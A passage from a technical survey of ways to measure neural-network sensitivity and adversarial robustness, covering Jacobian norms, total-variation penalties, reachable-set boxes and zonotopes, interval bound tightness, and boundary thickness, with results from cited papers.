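For trained networks, researchers have mostly measured average gradients at the data points instead of the lengths of particular paths. The two are closely related. Over a step in direction u that is short enough for the Jacobian J to stay constant, the path length per unit of input is ‖Ju‖. For a random u in d dimensions, the root-mean-square value of ‖Ju‖ is the Frobenius norm of J (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) divided by √d. The average Frobenius norm over a dataset therefore measures how long very short output paths are in random directions, but it doesn't capture what happens further from the data.

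In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) measured this norm for thousands of fully connected networks, using the Jacobian of the softmax probabilities. They also counted how often units switched on or off along a path made by sliding an image sideways, which keeps the path close to realistic images.

They first compared regions of input space by moving an MNIST network's input around ellipses. On an ellipse through three training images, both the Jacobian norm and the density of switches dropped sharply near the images and rose in between, especially when the three digits were different. On random ellipses far from any data, the sensitivity stayed uniform. The same network can therefore look stable or unstable depending on where the path runs.

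They then compared 2,160 networks that had all reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10. Those with a lower average Jacobian norm had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. The number of switches did not generally correlate with the gap, because it depends heavily on how many units a network has. This result concerns ordinary test accuracy and average-case sensitivity, both of which Novak and colleagues explicitly distinguish from adversarial robustness.

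The pattern was less consistent for individual images. Images with the very largest Jacobian norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones. Softmax can cause this because when a network is extremely confident, rightly or wrongly, its probabilities barely respond to changes in the logits. Measuring path length between probability vectors instead of logits changes which movements add to the length, but the result still depends on the scale of the logits.

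### Adversarial training as a penalty on average gradients

The link to adversarial training comes from a first-order approximation. For an l2 attack of size ε that takes a single step in the steepest direction, the loss ℓ becomes

ℓ(x + εd) ≈ ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₂.

Averaged over the training data, the last term is ε times the mean gradient norm of the loss. In *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018) call this mean the total variation and conclude that one-step adversarial training is a form of total-variation regularization. (For an l∞ attack, the l1 norm of the gradient replaces the l2 norm.) A Lipschitz penalty acts on the maximum gradient norm instead of the mean. In one dimension, "total variation" is the older mathematical name for the path length of a scalar function, and the mean used here weights each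 stretch of the path by how much data lies there.

Finlay and colleagues trained image classifiers with the two penalties, using the largest gradient in each training batch to estimate the maximum. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10. The distances are the smallest perturbations their attacks found.

| Training | Error on clean images | Median l2 adversarial distance | Mean loss gradient | Largest loss gradient |
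|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.07% | 0.09 | 1.90 | 85.2 |
| Total variation (0.01) | 3.58% | 0.30 | 0.59 | 32.1 |
| Total variation (0.01), Lipschitz (0.1) | 4.13% | 0.31 | 0.55 | 4.1 |
| Total variation (0.1), Lipschitz (0.1) | 5.37% | 0.48 | 1.19 | 32.0 |
| Total variation (0.1), Lipschitz (1) | 5.98% | 0.52 | 1.02 | 18.5 |

The first penalty cut the mean gradient by about two thirds and more than tripled the median distance, with no loss of accuracy. Adding a Lipschitz penalty then cut the largest gradient by a factor of almost eight, but the median distance barely changed. These two results favour the average over the maximum as a measure of typical robustness. The last two rows fit less well, because these networks were the most robust in the table and yet had about twice the mean gradient of the two above them. On CIFAR-100 the pattern was more regular, with the mean gradient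 falling from 5.19 to 2.10 as the median distance rose from 0.047 to 0.112.

Part of the difficulty is that a gradient at x describes only a small neighbourhood of x. Finlay and colleagues estimate the adversarial distance by dividing the increase in loss needed for a mistake by the gradient norm, which is exact only if the slope stays constant. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the gradient differed from its starting value by more than 250% on average along the line from an image to its one-step adversarial version. The one-step approximation also gives little protection against stronger l∞ attacks. At a radius of 8/255, the network in the fourth row got 91.6% of images wrong, compared with 54.2% for the multi-step adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. At an l2 distance of 100/255, the fourth-row network did better, with an error of 37.2% compared with roughly 90% for the multi-step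 network.

Scaling up the logits can also make the loss gradient nearly vanish at a correctly classified image without moving the decision boundary. A low mean loss gradient is therefore better evidence of robustness when attacks confirm it, as they did here.

### Local complexity

Total variation is computed from the gradient at each data point, but this doesn't explain why training would make those gradients small. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, relate total variation to the density of the network's kinks around the data, which they call the local complexity. In two dimensions, it is the total length of the kink lines inside a tiny disc, divided by the disc's area and averaged over the data. They add small random noise to the biases before taking the average, so that the result doesn't depend on the exact position of each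 kink.

Their total variation is the mean gradient norm of the network's score, not of its loss. They prove robustness for networks with a single input and a decision boundary at score 0. Suppose a point x has a score above γ, and the data density is at least c everywhere within ε of x. If the total variation is at most cγ, there is no adversarial example within ε of x.

The proof is a path-length argument. For the score to become negative within ε of x, it would have to fall by more than γ. The data density along that path is at least c, so the fall alone would contribute more than cγ to the total variation.

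The condition is restrictive and fails, for example, when the data are spread evenly over one interval that contains both classes. The score has to fall from above γ to below 0 somewhere in that interval, so the total variation always exceeds cγ and the theorem certifies nothing, even for points far from the boundary. If the two classes occupy separate intervals and the score changes only in the empty gap between them, the total variation can be zero and the theorem applies. The theorem therefore suits classifiers whose scores are flat around the data and steep only where there is little or no data.

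The one-input case also doesn't carry over to images. With a single input, every route from x to the boundary passes through all the points in between. An image has thousands of inputs, so the score can drop to zero along a narrow channel that takes up almost none of the volume around x. An attacker can still find such a channel, even though it barely affects an average.

Patel and Montúfar also prove a lower bound on local complexity. Apart from some correction terms, the bound is the total variation times the number of layers and a noise-dependent constant, divided by the largest Lipschitz constant of any later part of the network. A network with few kinks near the data must therefore have a low total variation, provided those Lipschitz constants are not too large. This condition is needed because multiplying the last layer's weights by ten raises both the total variation and the Lipschitz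 constants tenfold without moving the kinks or changing the local complexity.

In their main robustness experiment, Patel and Montúfar trained a four-layer network with 200 units per layer on 1,000 MNIST images, starting from weights at twice the standard scale. Late in training, local complexity and total variation fell while adversarial robustness rose. This result comes from one small network and doesn't show that any of these changes caused another. They report that the relationship between local complexity and total variation is more complex in other settings, partly because the Lipschitz constants also change during training.

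Sotoudeh and Thakur counted linear pieces and found mixed support for the idea that robust networks have fewer kinks. On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks had a median of 3.4 times as many pieces per unit of distance as networks trained with DiffAI, which trains on enclosures of the reachable outputs, and about 1.5 times as many as networks trained with PGD. On MNIST, the PGD-trained networks had slightly more pieces than the ordinary ones. The number of kinks doesn't measure how sharply the function bends at each one, so it can rise even if the output path gets shorter.

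### Harmless movement and the choice of path

Path length includes movement that makes the correct class more secure. We can easily remove some of this movement by tracking the difference between the top logit and one rival's, and adding up only its decreases. The rival cannot overtake until these decreases exceed the starting margin. For the zigzagging score in the earlier three-score example, this sum certifies the whole segment, while ordinary path length certified half. The sum still counts decreases that later increases undo.

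The choice of path is a bigger problem. For a linear score with 3,072 inputs, the output path in a random direction is on average about 1.4% as long as the path in the steepest direction. A network can therefore have short output paths in almost every direction we sample and still be easy to attack. The number of pieces also depends on direction. In ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, Sotoudeh and Thakur found that paths towards a one-step adversarial example had a median of 1.78 times as many pieces per unit of distance as paths in a random direction.

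One approach is to follow the path an attack takes. *A Geometrical Approach to Evaluate the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) does this for one input at a time with the Adversarial Converging Time Score. Each output of the network, plotted against the input, forms a surface. As an attack changes the input, the output values move along their surfaces towards a point where two surfaces meet and the decision changes. The score estimates the time this takes, so a higher score means a more robust input. Two images with the same output margin can have different scores because the surfaces have different shapes around different inputs.

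In the simplest case, if the top logit leads by 3 and the attack closes the gap at a rate of 6 per unit of input change, the time is 0.5. Rescaling the logits changes the lead and the rate by the same factor, so the time stays the same. Movement that doesn't close the gap doesn't affect the time either. In tests on ImageNet, the score took less computation than CLEVER, the sampled-gradient score of Weng and colleagues, and measured robustness better.

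The estimate comes with no guarantee. If the attack changes the decision at the estimated distance, that distance is an upper bound on the adversarial distance, as with any successful attack. If the rate changes before the boundary, the estimate can be too high or too low. A poorly chosen attack direction closes the gap slowly, which makes a fragile input look robust.

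## Image size as a measure of sensitivity

Path length describes the output's movement along one route at a time. The image of a perturbation set B is the set of all outputs that inputs in B can produce,

F(B) = { F(x′) : x′ in B },

so it covers every route at once. Its size can mean three things:

- The diameter is the largest distance between any two outputs in the image.
- The width of an output is the largest value that its logit takes over B minus the smallest. A network with ten classes has ten widths.
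- The volume is the K-dimensional volume of the image, or its area if there are only two classes.

In practice, "volume" usually means the volume of the smallest axis-aligned box that contains the image, which is the product of the box's side lengths.

Suppose the two logits of a network move along a straight line from (5, 2) to (1, 4) as the input varies over B. The image has widths 4 and 2 and a diameter of about 4.47. It is a line segment, so its area is 0, but the box around it has an area of 8. The decision changes partway along the segment.

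### Why the exact image is hard to compute

A ReLU network maps each of its linear pieces within B to a flat-sided solid. The image of B is the union of these solids and is usually not convex. Each ReLU unit that can be on or off within B can double the number of pieces. Kopetzki and Günnemann (2020), in *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models*, give a worst case of 2¹⁵⁰ pieces, or about 10⁴⁵, for a network with five hidden layers of 30 units each.

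Kopetzki and Günnemann also tried an existing exact method on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species with four measurements each. The network had one hidden layer of four units. The method took about 15 milliseconds when ε was 0.01 or below, but when ε was 0.02 it had not finished after three days. Four units allow at most 16 pieces, so the number of pieces can't explain the slowdown. They suggest that the method is slow because it describes each set as an intersection of half-spaces, and applying ReLU to such a description can take exponential time.

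### Computing the box

The box needs only two numbers per output. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks*, use its volume as their measure of a network's sensitivity. To compute it, they

1. find the smallest value of one logit over the perturbation set,
2. find the largest value of the same logit, by minimizing its negative,
3. repeat this for every logit and multiply the widths.

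Each minimization is still hard because the ReLU units make the constraints piecewise linear. Wang and colleagues solve it in two ways. The first uses Reluplex, a solver that extends the simplex method for linear programs to handle ReLU. They use Reluplex to check whether any allowed input can push the logit past a candidate bound. If not, the bound is valid and they try a tighter one. This binary search can bring the bound as close to the true extreme as they like, but it can take hours for a network with a few thousand units.

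The second way replaces each ReLU with linear constraints. Suppose the value z entering a unit must lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The true output is max(0, z). The relaxed problem allows any output that is at least 0, at least z, and at most

u(z − l)/(u − l),

which is the straight line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Since the relaxed problem allows everything that the network can do and more, its minimum can only be lower and its maximum only higher. The resulting box therefore always contains the image.

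Even this linear program is too slow to solve at every training step. Each linear minimization problem has a dual, a companion maximization problem, and any point that satisfies the dual's constraints gives a lower bound on the original minimum. Wang and colleagues use a formula by Kolter and Wong that picks a good dual point directly. The bound is looser than the linear program's solution, but a laptop with a graphics card can compute it quickly. On nearly 200 networks, the volume from this method was usually close to that from Reluplex, but in at least one case it was far too large.

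Interval bound propagation (IBP) needs even less computation. It replaces the output of every layer with a box. If a box has centre c and radius r in each coordinate, a layer with weights W and biases b turns it into a box with centre Wc + b and radius |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. IBP then applies ReLU separately to the upper and lower ends of each interval.

The earlier ReLU network for |x|, max(0, x) + max(0, −x), shows the difference in precision. If x ranges from −1 to 1, each unit's output ranges from 0 to 1, so interval propagation gives a range of 0 to 2 for the sum. The true range is 0 to 1. Like the layer-by-layer Lipschitz bound, interval propagation overestimates by a factor of two because it allows both units to be active at once. The linear relaxation bounds the two units above by (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1, so it gives the exact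 range.

### Zonotopes from outside and inside

A box records no relationship between the outputs. Kopetzki and Günnemann use zonotopes, which do. A zonotope consists of all the points

c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + βₙgₙ,

where c is the centre, each g is a vector known as a generator, and each β can take any value from −1 to 1. The line from (5, 2) to (1, 4) is a zonotope with centre (3, 3) and a single generator, (2, −1). It represents the image exactly, while the box around it includes points such as (5, 4) that the network never outputs.

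A linear layer maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope by transforming its centre and generators. ReLU is harder to handle because its output can be non-convex. For example, a zonotope with centre (6, 1) and generators (3, 0), (2, 3) and (0, 0.5) has a first coordinate that ranges from 1 to 11, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The second coordinate ranges from −2.5 to 4.5, so ReLU flattens the part below zero onto the horizontal axis, and the resulting set is no longer convex.

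Kopetzki and Günnemann treat the parts above and below the axis separately. For an outer approximation, they cover each part with a zonotope whose generators are shortened copies of the originals. In this example, the second generator can shrink by a quarter for the upper part, so the covering zonotope reaches down to −1 instead of −2.5. For an inner approximation, they solve a linear program that scales the generators down as little as possible while keeping the zonotope within its part.

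The lead of class a over class b is lowest at

c_a − c_b − Σ |gᵢ,ₐ − gᵢ,ᵦ|

for each zonotope in the approximation, where gᵢ,ₐ is the entry of generator i for class a. On the line from (5, 2) to (1, 4) this gives 3 − 3 − 3 = −3, which is the lead at the far end. If the lead is positive for every rival throughout the outer approximation, the input has a certificate. If it is negative somewhere in the inner approximation, an adversarial example must exist. Running both methods at several values of ε therefore gives a lower and an upper bound on the adversarial distance.

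In tests on small networks, the outer method certified about as many inputs as existing verification methods for l∞ balls, and the inner method found about as many failures as PGD. Both did better than these existing methods on perturbation sets that link the input features, such as a brightness change that raises them all together.

The inner approximation also shows that sampling can badly underestimate the size of an image. Kopetzki and Günnemann computed the outputs of a network that compresses and reconstructs MNIST digits at a billion corners of the perturbation set. For each pixel, the outputs covered a range about half as wide as that of the inner approximation, which contains only values the network can reach.

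The number of zonotopes can double with every unit, so larger networks need a limit. At the limit, the outer method merges the smallest zonotopes into a box and the inner method drops them. Both methods remain valid but become less precise. The tested networks were tiny by the standards of image classification. The MNIST classifier had 15 hidden units and received 30 numbers per image instead of 784 pixels.

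Widths are easiest to justify for regression models, which predict a number and have no decision boundary. Kopetzki and Günnemann count such a model as robust if, on standardized scales, no output's width exceeds the width of the input set. They add a penalty to the loss when one does. The penalty made the images smaller but raised the test error from 0.20 to 0.24 on a dataset about the age of shellfish and from 0.12 to 0.18 on one about aircraft noise.

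### The volume penalty

Wang and colleagues first asked whether networks with a lower training loss also have smaller images. They used methods from computational chemistry to explore the loss of an Iris network with three hidden layers of 25 units, moving from one local minimum to the next through the saddle points between them. They found 763 minima in 20 hours on a laptop. They then used Reluplex to compute the box volume for each minimum, letting each measurement change by 5%, 10% or 20% of its range in the dataset. They plot the results for 10%, where networks at lower minima tended to have smaller volumes.

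This trend alone is weak evidence about robustness, because these networks were not tested with attacks. The training loss included a penalty on the squared weights, so some minima may have had a high loss because their weights were large, and large weights also make the image larger.

During ordinary training on Iris, the volume rose and fell without a clear pattern. Wang and colleagues therefore added it to the loss, multiplied by 10⁻⁶. On MNIST, they compared this volume penalty with two others, one on the spectral norms of the weight matrices and one on the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. Each pixel could change by up to 5% of its range. The table gives the results on test data. The possible-attack error is the share of images for which the relaxation could not rule out an adversarial example.

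| Penalty | Clean error | Possible-attack error | Box volume | Typical side length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.92% | 96.55% | 4.58 × 10¹² | 18.5 |
| Spectral norm | 0.95% | 97.53% | 7.11 × 10¹³ | 24.3 |
| Jacobian | 2.74% | 71.73% | 4.45 × 10⁷ | 5.8 |
| Volume | 2.26% | 12.62% | 5.53 × 10³ | 2.4 |

The last column gives the box's typical side length, which is the tenth root of the volume because the box has ten dimensions. The volume penalty reduced the volume by a factor of more than 800 million, but the typical side length by a factor of only about eight. The side lengths are rough, since a few images with very large boxes can dominate an average volume.

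Because the penalty grows with the tenth power of side length, it sets a soft limit of around 4 on the typical side length and has little influence below that. If every side has length 8, the penalty is about 1,000, far more than the rest of the loss. It falls to about 1 at length 4 and about 0.001 at length 2.

Each of the three penalties reduced the quantity it targeted, but only the volume penalty brought the possible-attack error below 70%. The network with the volume penalty had a much lower possible-attack error than the network with the Jacobian penalty, even though its Jacobian loss was higher (7.75 compared with 2.75). This is some evidence that the size of the whole image matters more than the steepness at the data points.

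But the possible-attack error is only an upper bound on the share of images with an adversarial example. It uses the same relaxation as the volume penalty, so the penalty could have lowered the error by making the relaxation more precise, without making the network harder to attack. The accuracy a verifier can prove is sometimes far below the accuracy measured under attack. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) used PGD to train an MNIST network for *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of training methods for certification. The network classified 98.97% of test images correctly under attack at an l∞ radius of 0.1, but their verifier could not certify any of the first ten images, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

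A second experiment by Wang and colleagues gives direct evidence against volume as a measure of robustness. They compared the volume penalty with Kolter and Wong's training method, which minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The networks in this experiment had one convolutional layer instead of two.

| Training | Clean error | Possible-attack error | Box volume | Typical side length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
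| Baseline | 2.38% | 91.23% | 1.27 × 10¹² | 16.2 |
| Kolter–Wong | 7.30% | 14.54% | 2.12 × 10⁵ | 3.4 |
| Volume penalty | 3.25% | 24.50% | 8.65 × 10³ | 2.5 |

The Kolter–Wong network's volume was about 25 times that of the network with the volume penalty, but its possible-attack error was ten percentage points lower. One reason is that the worst-case loss depends only on the differences between logits, so it doesn't penalize movement that leaves them unchanged. The comparison also favours Kolter–Wong training, because the error comes from the same relaxation that this method optimizes. Wang and colleagues trained each network only once, so some of the difference may be chance.

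They attribute the Kolter–Wong network's higher clean error to overfitting. Their figures don't support this, because the network's error was higher on the training data (8.02%) than on the test data (7.30%).

### Where volume misleads

The volume is the product of the output widths, so it is zero if any output stays constant. Suppose a classifier's logits are 5, 2 and 1, and some perturbation lowers the first to 1 while the other two never change. The widths are 4, 0 and 0, so the volume is 0, yet the decision changes. In training, the gradient of the penalty with respect to any one width is proportional to the product of the others, so training can make the penalty small by making a few outputs almost constant and leaving the rest wide.

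Like the Lipschitz constant, volume counts movement that all the logits share. If all three logits in this example rise and fall together by up to 10, each width is 20 and the box has a volume of 8,000, even though the decision never changes.

Multiplying the logits by c multiplies the volume by c to the power of the number of classes, so with ten classes, doubling the logits multiplies the volume by 1,024. Dividing the first baseline network's logits by 7.8 would reduce its typical side length from 18.5 to 2.4 without changing any decision. The possible-attack error would stay at 96.55%, because it depends only on the sign of each bounded difference. Scale alone therefore can't explain the improvement in this error that Wang and colleagues found, though it could account for any amount of the change in volume.

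In *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024) enclose the image in a zonotope and penalize its F-radius, the square root of the sum of all the generators' squared entries. This avoids the problem with products, because the F-radius is zero only if the zonotope is a single point, so a long, thin image still counts as large. During training, each point in the enclosure has its own gradient, which combines a term for accuracy with one that pulls it towards the centre. The resulting small enclosures also make verification easier, because larger sets generally lead to larger approximation errors in later layers. But the F-radius still counts movement that all the logits share, and it grows with their scale.

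### Widths of logit differences

As with displacement, measuring the differences between logits removes the shared movement. For each rival j of the correct class y, let

D_j(x′) = F_j(x′) − F_y(x′).

Suppose the logits 5, 2 and 1 all shift together by up to 10 in either direction. The second and third logits minus the first stay at −3 and −4, so the widths of these differences are 0. The box around the separate logits can't certify this input, because it includes points where the first logit is −5 and the second is 12.

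*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that the smallest box around the differences is enough to determine whether class y wins everywhere in the perturbation set. It does if and only if the upper end of every D_j is negative. A box normally loses information about which values occur together, but that information isn't needed here because the safe region, where every difference is negative, also has sides parallel to the axes. This form is now standard in certified training, which trains networks to be easy to certify. For example, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) defines interval propagation as a way to bound the differences.

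The width of a difference still includes movement away from the decision boundary and scales with the logits. We can fix both problems by taking the largest upper end among the differences and dividing it by the output margin M(x). The result is −1 for an unperturbed input and reaches 0 when the perturbation set first touches the boundary. This ratio is the negative of the worst-case margin divided by the original margin, so it no longer measures the size of the image.

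### The tightness of interval bounds

A computed width is the true width times some factor of looseness. If each of ten widths is twice as large as it should be, the box has 1,024 times the correct volume. Mao, Müller and colleagues measure this looseness for interval propagation. Their tightness is

τ = (width of the smallest box) / (width of the box from interval propagation),

so τ = 1 means that interval propagation loses nothing, and τ = 0.01 means that its box is a hundred times too wide.

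For a network with two linear layers and no ReLU, the smallest box has radius |W₂W₁|ε and the propagated box has radius |W₂||W₁|ε. Suppose the first layer copies an input x into two units and the second computes the first unit minus half the second. The output is 0.5x, so the true radius is 0.5ε. Interval propagation misses this cancellation and adds the two magnitudes, ε and 0.5ε, to get 1.5ε. The ratio of the true radius to the propagated one, τ, is therefore one third.

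Perfect tightness requires all the paths from a given input to a given output to have the same sign. So if all the weights are non-zero and the product W₂W₁ is a 10 × 10 matrix, only 19 of its 100 signs can be chosen freely. In a random two-layer linear network with 500 hidden units, the expected width of the smallest box is about 0.056 times that of the propagated box. This ratio falls with the square root of the number of hidden units and exponentially with depth.

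Multiplying the weights by a constant changes the size of both boxes but not their ratio, so rescaling affects volume but not tightness. However, tightness measures the quality of the bound, not the robustness of the network. The table gives Mao, Müller and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 at an l∞ radius of 2/255. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.

| Training method | Tightness | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
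|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% | not given |
| COLT (no interval bounds) | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R (interval bounds as a weak penalty) | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR (intervals on a small box around an attack) | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP (intervals on the whole perturbation set) | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |

Networks with tighter bounds consistently had lower clean accuracy. The network with the best certified accuracy had interval boxes about thirty times too wide, which is possible because the certificates come from more precise methods than interval propagation. The order changed at a radius of 8/255, where SABR and IBP, both with a tightness of at least 0.95, had a certified accuracy of about 31%, compared with less than 28% for COLT and IBP-R.

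*CTBENCH* reports a similar pattern among methods that were all carefully tuned. At 2/255, IBP certified 56.0% of CIFAR-10 test images, and MTL-IBP, which mixes the interval loss with a PGD loss, certified 64.4%. At 8/255, they certified 35.3% and 35.4%, though MTL-IBP was still nearly six percentage points more accurate on clean images.

Training with intervals usually gives better results than training with linear relaxations or zonotopes, even though these approximate the image more precisely. Mao, Müller and colleagues cite earlier work that found that tighter bounds make optimization harder. They also show that interval training itself increases tightness, by an amount that depends mostly on the size of the box it propagates. This explains why methods such as SABR use small boxes. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all the leading methods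 now combine interval bounds with adversarial training to avoid regularizing the network too much.

*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) applies the idea to networks that process sequences. It measures looseness as the reciprocal of a version of tightness for the margin, and studies how interval bounds change as the context gets longer. Earlier research on tightness focused on how training and architecture affect it at a fixed input size.

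### Radius and dimension in hidden layers

The methods so far measure the image at the output, where each axis corresponds to a class. A hidden layer may have thousands of units, and its individual axes have little meaning. In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) use two measures from computational neuroscience that don't require each axis to have a meaning.

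The radius R and dimension D describe how hard it is for a linear classifier to separate one image from others. The position of a flat surface that separates several sets of points depends on only a few points in each set, or on weighted averages of them, known as anchor points. R is the root-mean-square distance of the anchor points from the centre of the set, averaged over many random separation problems. D is roughly the number of directions in which the anchor points spread out. Dapello and colleagues combine the two into a width, R√D, because a linear classifier can separate about the same number of sets when R√D is the same. A radius of 5 in 4 dimensions and a radius of 1 in 100 dimensions both give a width of 10.

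One study perturbed each of 100 ImageNet photographs 50 times within an l∞ radius of 8/255, using a one-step attack from random starting points. The width of the resulting sets grew from layer to layer in an ordinary ResNet-50 but stayed roughly constant in an adversarially trained one. These measurements are not guaranteed to be accurate, since 50 samples can miss most of the l∞ ball's image in such a large space, but random perturbations gave similar results.

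A third kind of network, VOneResNet-50, doesn't fit the pattern. Its first stage is modelled on the primate visual cortex and adds random noise to its activations. The network is more robust than an ordinary ResNet-50, although its images also expand, and they become highly entangled where the noise enters.

The noise makes this possible because it spreads out the activations that even an unperturbed photograph produces in this network. For small perturbations, Dapello and colleagues found that the perturbed sets of activations were about as easy to separate as the unperturbed ones, and that the two sets for the same photograph overlapped. A small attack therefore moves the activations little further than the noise already does. Too much noise makes different classes overlap as well, which lowers accuracy on clean images.

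Dapello and colleagues found the same effect in networks that recognize spoken words. They also found that a network trained with noise but evaluated without it was still more robust than one trained without noise, and its images resembled those of an adversarially trained network. Noise therefore seems to change what the later layers learn during training, in addition to masking small perturbations when the network is in use.

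## Boundary thickness

Boundary thickness is a distance in the input space, whereas path length and image size measure movement in the output space. The thickness is roughly how far an input moves as the classifier goes from fairly confident to undecided. Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* as a generalization of the margin that is easier to measure.

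Take two inputs x and x′ that the network assigns to different classes, i and j. At each point on the segment between them, let g be the softmax probability of class i minus that of class j. It is positive at x, zero where the two classes tie, and negative at x′. Now choose two levels α and β between −1 and 1, with α below β. The boundary thickness is

E[ ‖x − x′‖ × (share of the segment on which α < g < β) ],

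where E is the average over many pairs. Suppose a segment has length 2 and g falls steadily along it from 0.9 to −0.9. Then g lies between 0 and 0.75 for about 42% of the way, and the segment contributes 0.83 to the average.

### How to measure it

The result depends on the two levels and on how we choose the pairs. For ordinary networks, Yang and colleagues

1. pick a training image x at random and note its predicted class,
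2. pick another class at random and run an l2 PGD attack towards it, with 20 steps of size 0.2, staying within a distance of 1.0 from x,
3. evaluate the network at 128 evenly spaced points between x and the attacked image x′,
4. add up the lengths of the parts where g lies between 0 and 0.75,
5. repeat this for 320 images and take the average.

α is set to 0 because, by symmetry, using −0.75 would only double the expected result. Distances are measured between normalized images, which makes them about five times as large as on the usual 0-to-1 pixel scale. An attack of size 1.0 is therefore about 0.2 on the usual scale.

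The whole procedure takes little compute: 6,400 attack steps and about 41,000 evaluations of the network. One reviewer, in the peer reviews that NeurIPS (2020) published alongside the paper, thought 320 samples rather few. In their published reply, Yang and colleagues reported a standard deviation of 0.037 between repeated runs, which fell to 0.020 with 1,280 samples. These figures reflect sampling noise but not any error from attacks that move in a poor direction.

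Joining pairs of training images from different classes, with no attack, would take even less computation, but these segments usually cross the boundary at an angle, which inflates the measured thickness. At 60 degrees to the perpendicular, the part of a segment between the two levels is twice as long as it would be along the perpendicular. Yang and colleagues got much larger values this way, though the ranking of their training methods stayed the same.

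Measuring thickness on random pairs also misses oscillation. If g swings between 1 and −1 ten times along a segment instead of falling once, the share of the segment where g is between 0 and 0.75 can be the same, even though the nearest change of decision, which an attack tends to find, is much closer to x.

### The linear case

For a linear classifier with two classes, let u = w·x + b be the difference between the two logits. The probability of the first class is σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), so g depends only on u:

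g(u) = 2σ(u) − 1, with inverse g⁻¹(v) = ln((1 + v)/(1 − v)).

The attack moves the input straight towards the boundary, parallel to w, and each unit of distance changes u by ‖w‖. Since g always increases with u, it lies between α and β exactly while u lies between g⁻¹(α) and g⁻¹(β). The length of that part of the segment is therefore

thickness = (g⁻¹(β) − g⁻¹(α)) / ‖w‖,

provided the segment is long enough to pass through both levels.

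With α = 0 and β = 0.75, the numerator is ln 7, or about 1.95, so a classifier with ‖w‖ = 1 has a thickness of about 1.95. Multiplying w and b by 10 reduces the thickness to about 0.195 but does not move the boundary w·x + b = 0.

Dividing w and b by 10 should raise the thickness to 19.5, but an attack can move an input that starts 3 units from the boundary at most 3 units before reaching it. The table shows this input in all three cases, assuming the attack is large enough to reach the boundary.

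| ‖w‖ | g at the input | Measured thickness | Adversarial distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.95 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.195 | 3 |

The measured thickness is the smaller of the adversarial distance and 1.95/‖w‖, so it depends on the classifier's confidence as well as on geometry. For an unconfident classifier it equals the distance to the boundary, and for a confident one it depends only on how steeply the logits change.

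### The margin as a special case

A support vector machine is a linear classifier that makes the gap between two classes as wide as possible. By convention, w is scaled so that u is 1 or −1 at the training points on the edges of the gap. Setting β to g(1), which is about 0.46, and α to −0.46 gives a thickness of 2/‖w‖, which equals the width of the gap. This equality depends on the scaling convention, and ordinary neural network training does not fix the scale of the logits in the same way.

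For other classifiers, Yang and colleagues set α = 0 and β = 1 and take x′ to be the nearest point at which class i ties with another class. Then g is positive all the way to x′, because an earlier tie would be nearer, and softmax keeps it below 1. The whole segment therefore counts toward the thickness, and its length is the adversarial distance. The smallest such length over a dataset is the dataset's margin. One reviewer objected that thickness and margin are quite different quantities, because thickness is an average and the margin is a minimum. Yang and colleagues replied that other researchers also use average margins.

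### Bounds on thickness and on robustness

A Lipschitz constant gives a lower bound on thickness. For g to reach 0.75, the logit of class i must exceed that of class j by at least 1.95, regardless of the number of classes. If the difference between the two logits has Lipschitz constant L, a segment from g = 0.75 to a tie must have a length of at least 1.95/L between the two levels.

Thickness is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the adversarial distance. When α = 0 and the segment crosses the boundary once, both quantities are at most the distance to the boundary in the direction of the attack, so either may be larger. If the attack also finds the nearest boundary point, the thickness is a lower bound on the adversarial distance.

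This gives some reason to expect classifiers with thick boundaries to be more robust. A confidently classified input has to cross the whole band between the two levels before its class changes, so a wide band keeps it far from the boundary. Yang and colleagues illustrate the opposite case, a thin boundary with little robustness, using points arranged in a chessboard of 81 squares separated by gaps of 0.6. A network trained on these points put its boundaries in the gaps. The researchers then shifted each square slightly up or down along a third axis. As the shift grew from 0.01 to 0.08, the network switched abruptly to separating the classes along that axis, where the narrow space between them forces the boundary to be thin and a tiny perturbation is enough to change the decision.

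However, a boundary can also be thin when every input is far from it. Suppose the logit difference is 10 on one side and −10 on the other, with a drop of slope 200 in between. The thickness is about 0.01, even if every input is one unit away from the boundary. Another reviewer raised this objection, arguing that thickness measures slope more than width. The objection is serious because Hein and Andriushchenko's ideal robust classifier, which is nearly constant with sharp transitions, has this shape. Yang and colleagues conceded that thickness is misleading here but called the example too simple to represent real networks. Their defence of the measure therefore rests on experiments, in which steep boundaries in real networks were associated with overfitting and low robustness.

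### Weight decay and mixup

The first experiment compared three ways of training on CIFAR-10: without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), with the standard amount, and with mixup. Mixup trains on blends of two examples. A blend of 70% of a cat image and 30% of a truck image has the label "70% cat, 30% truck".

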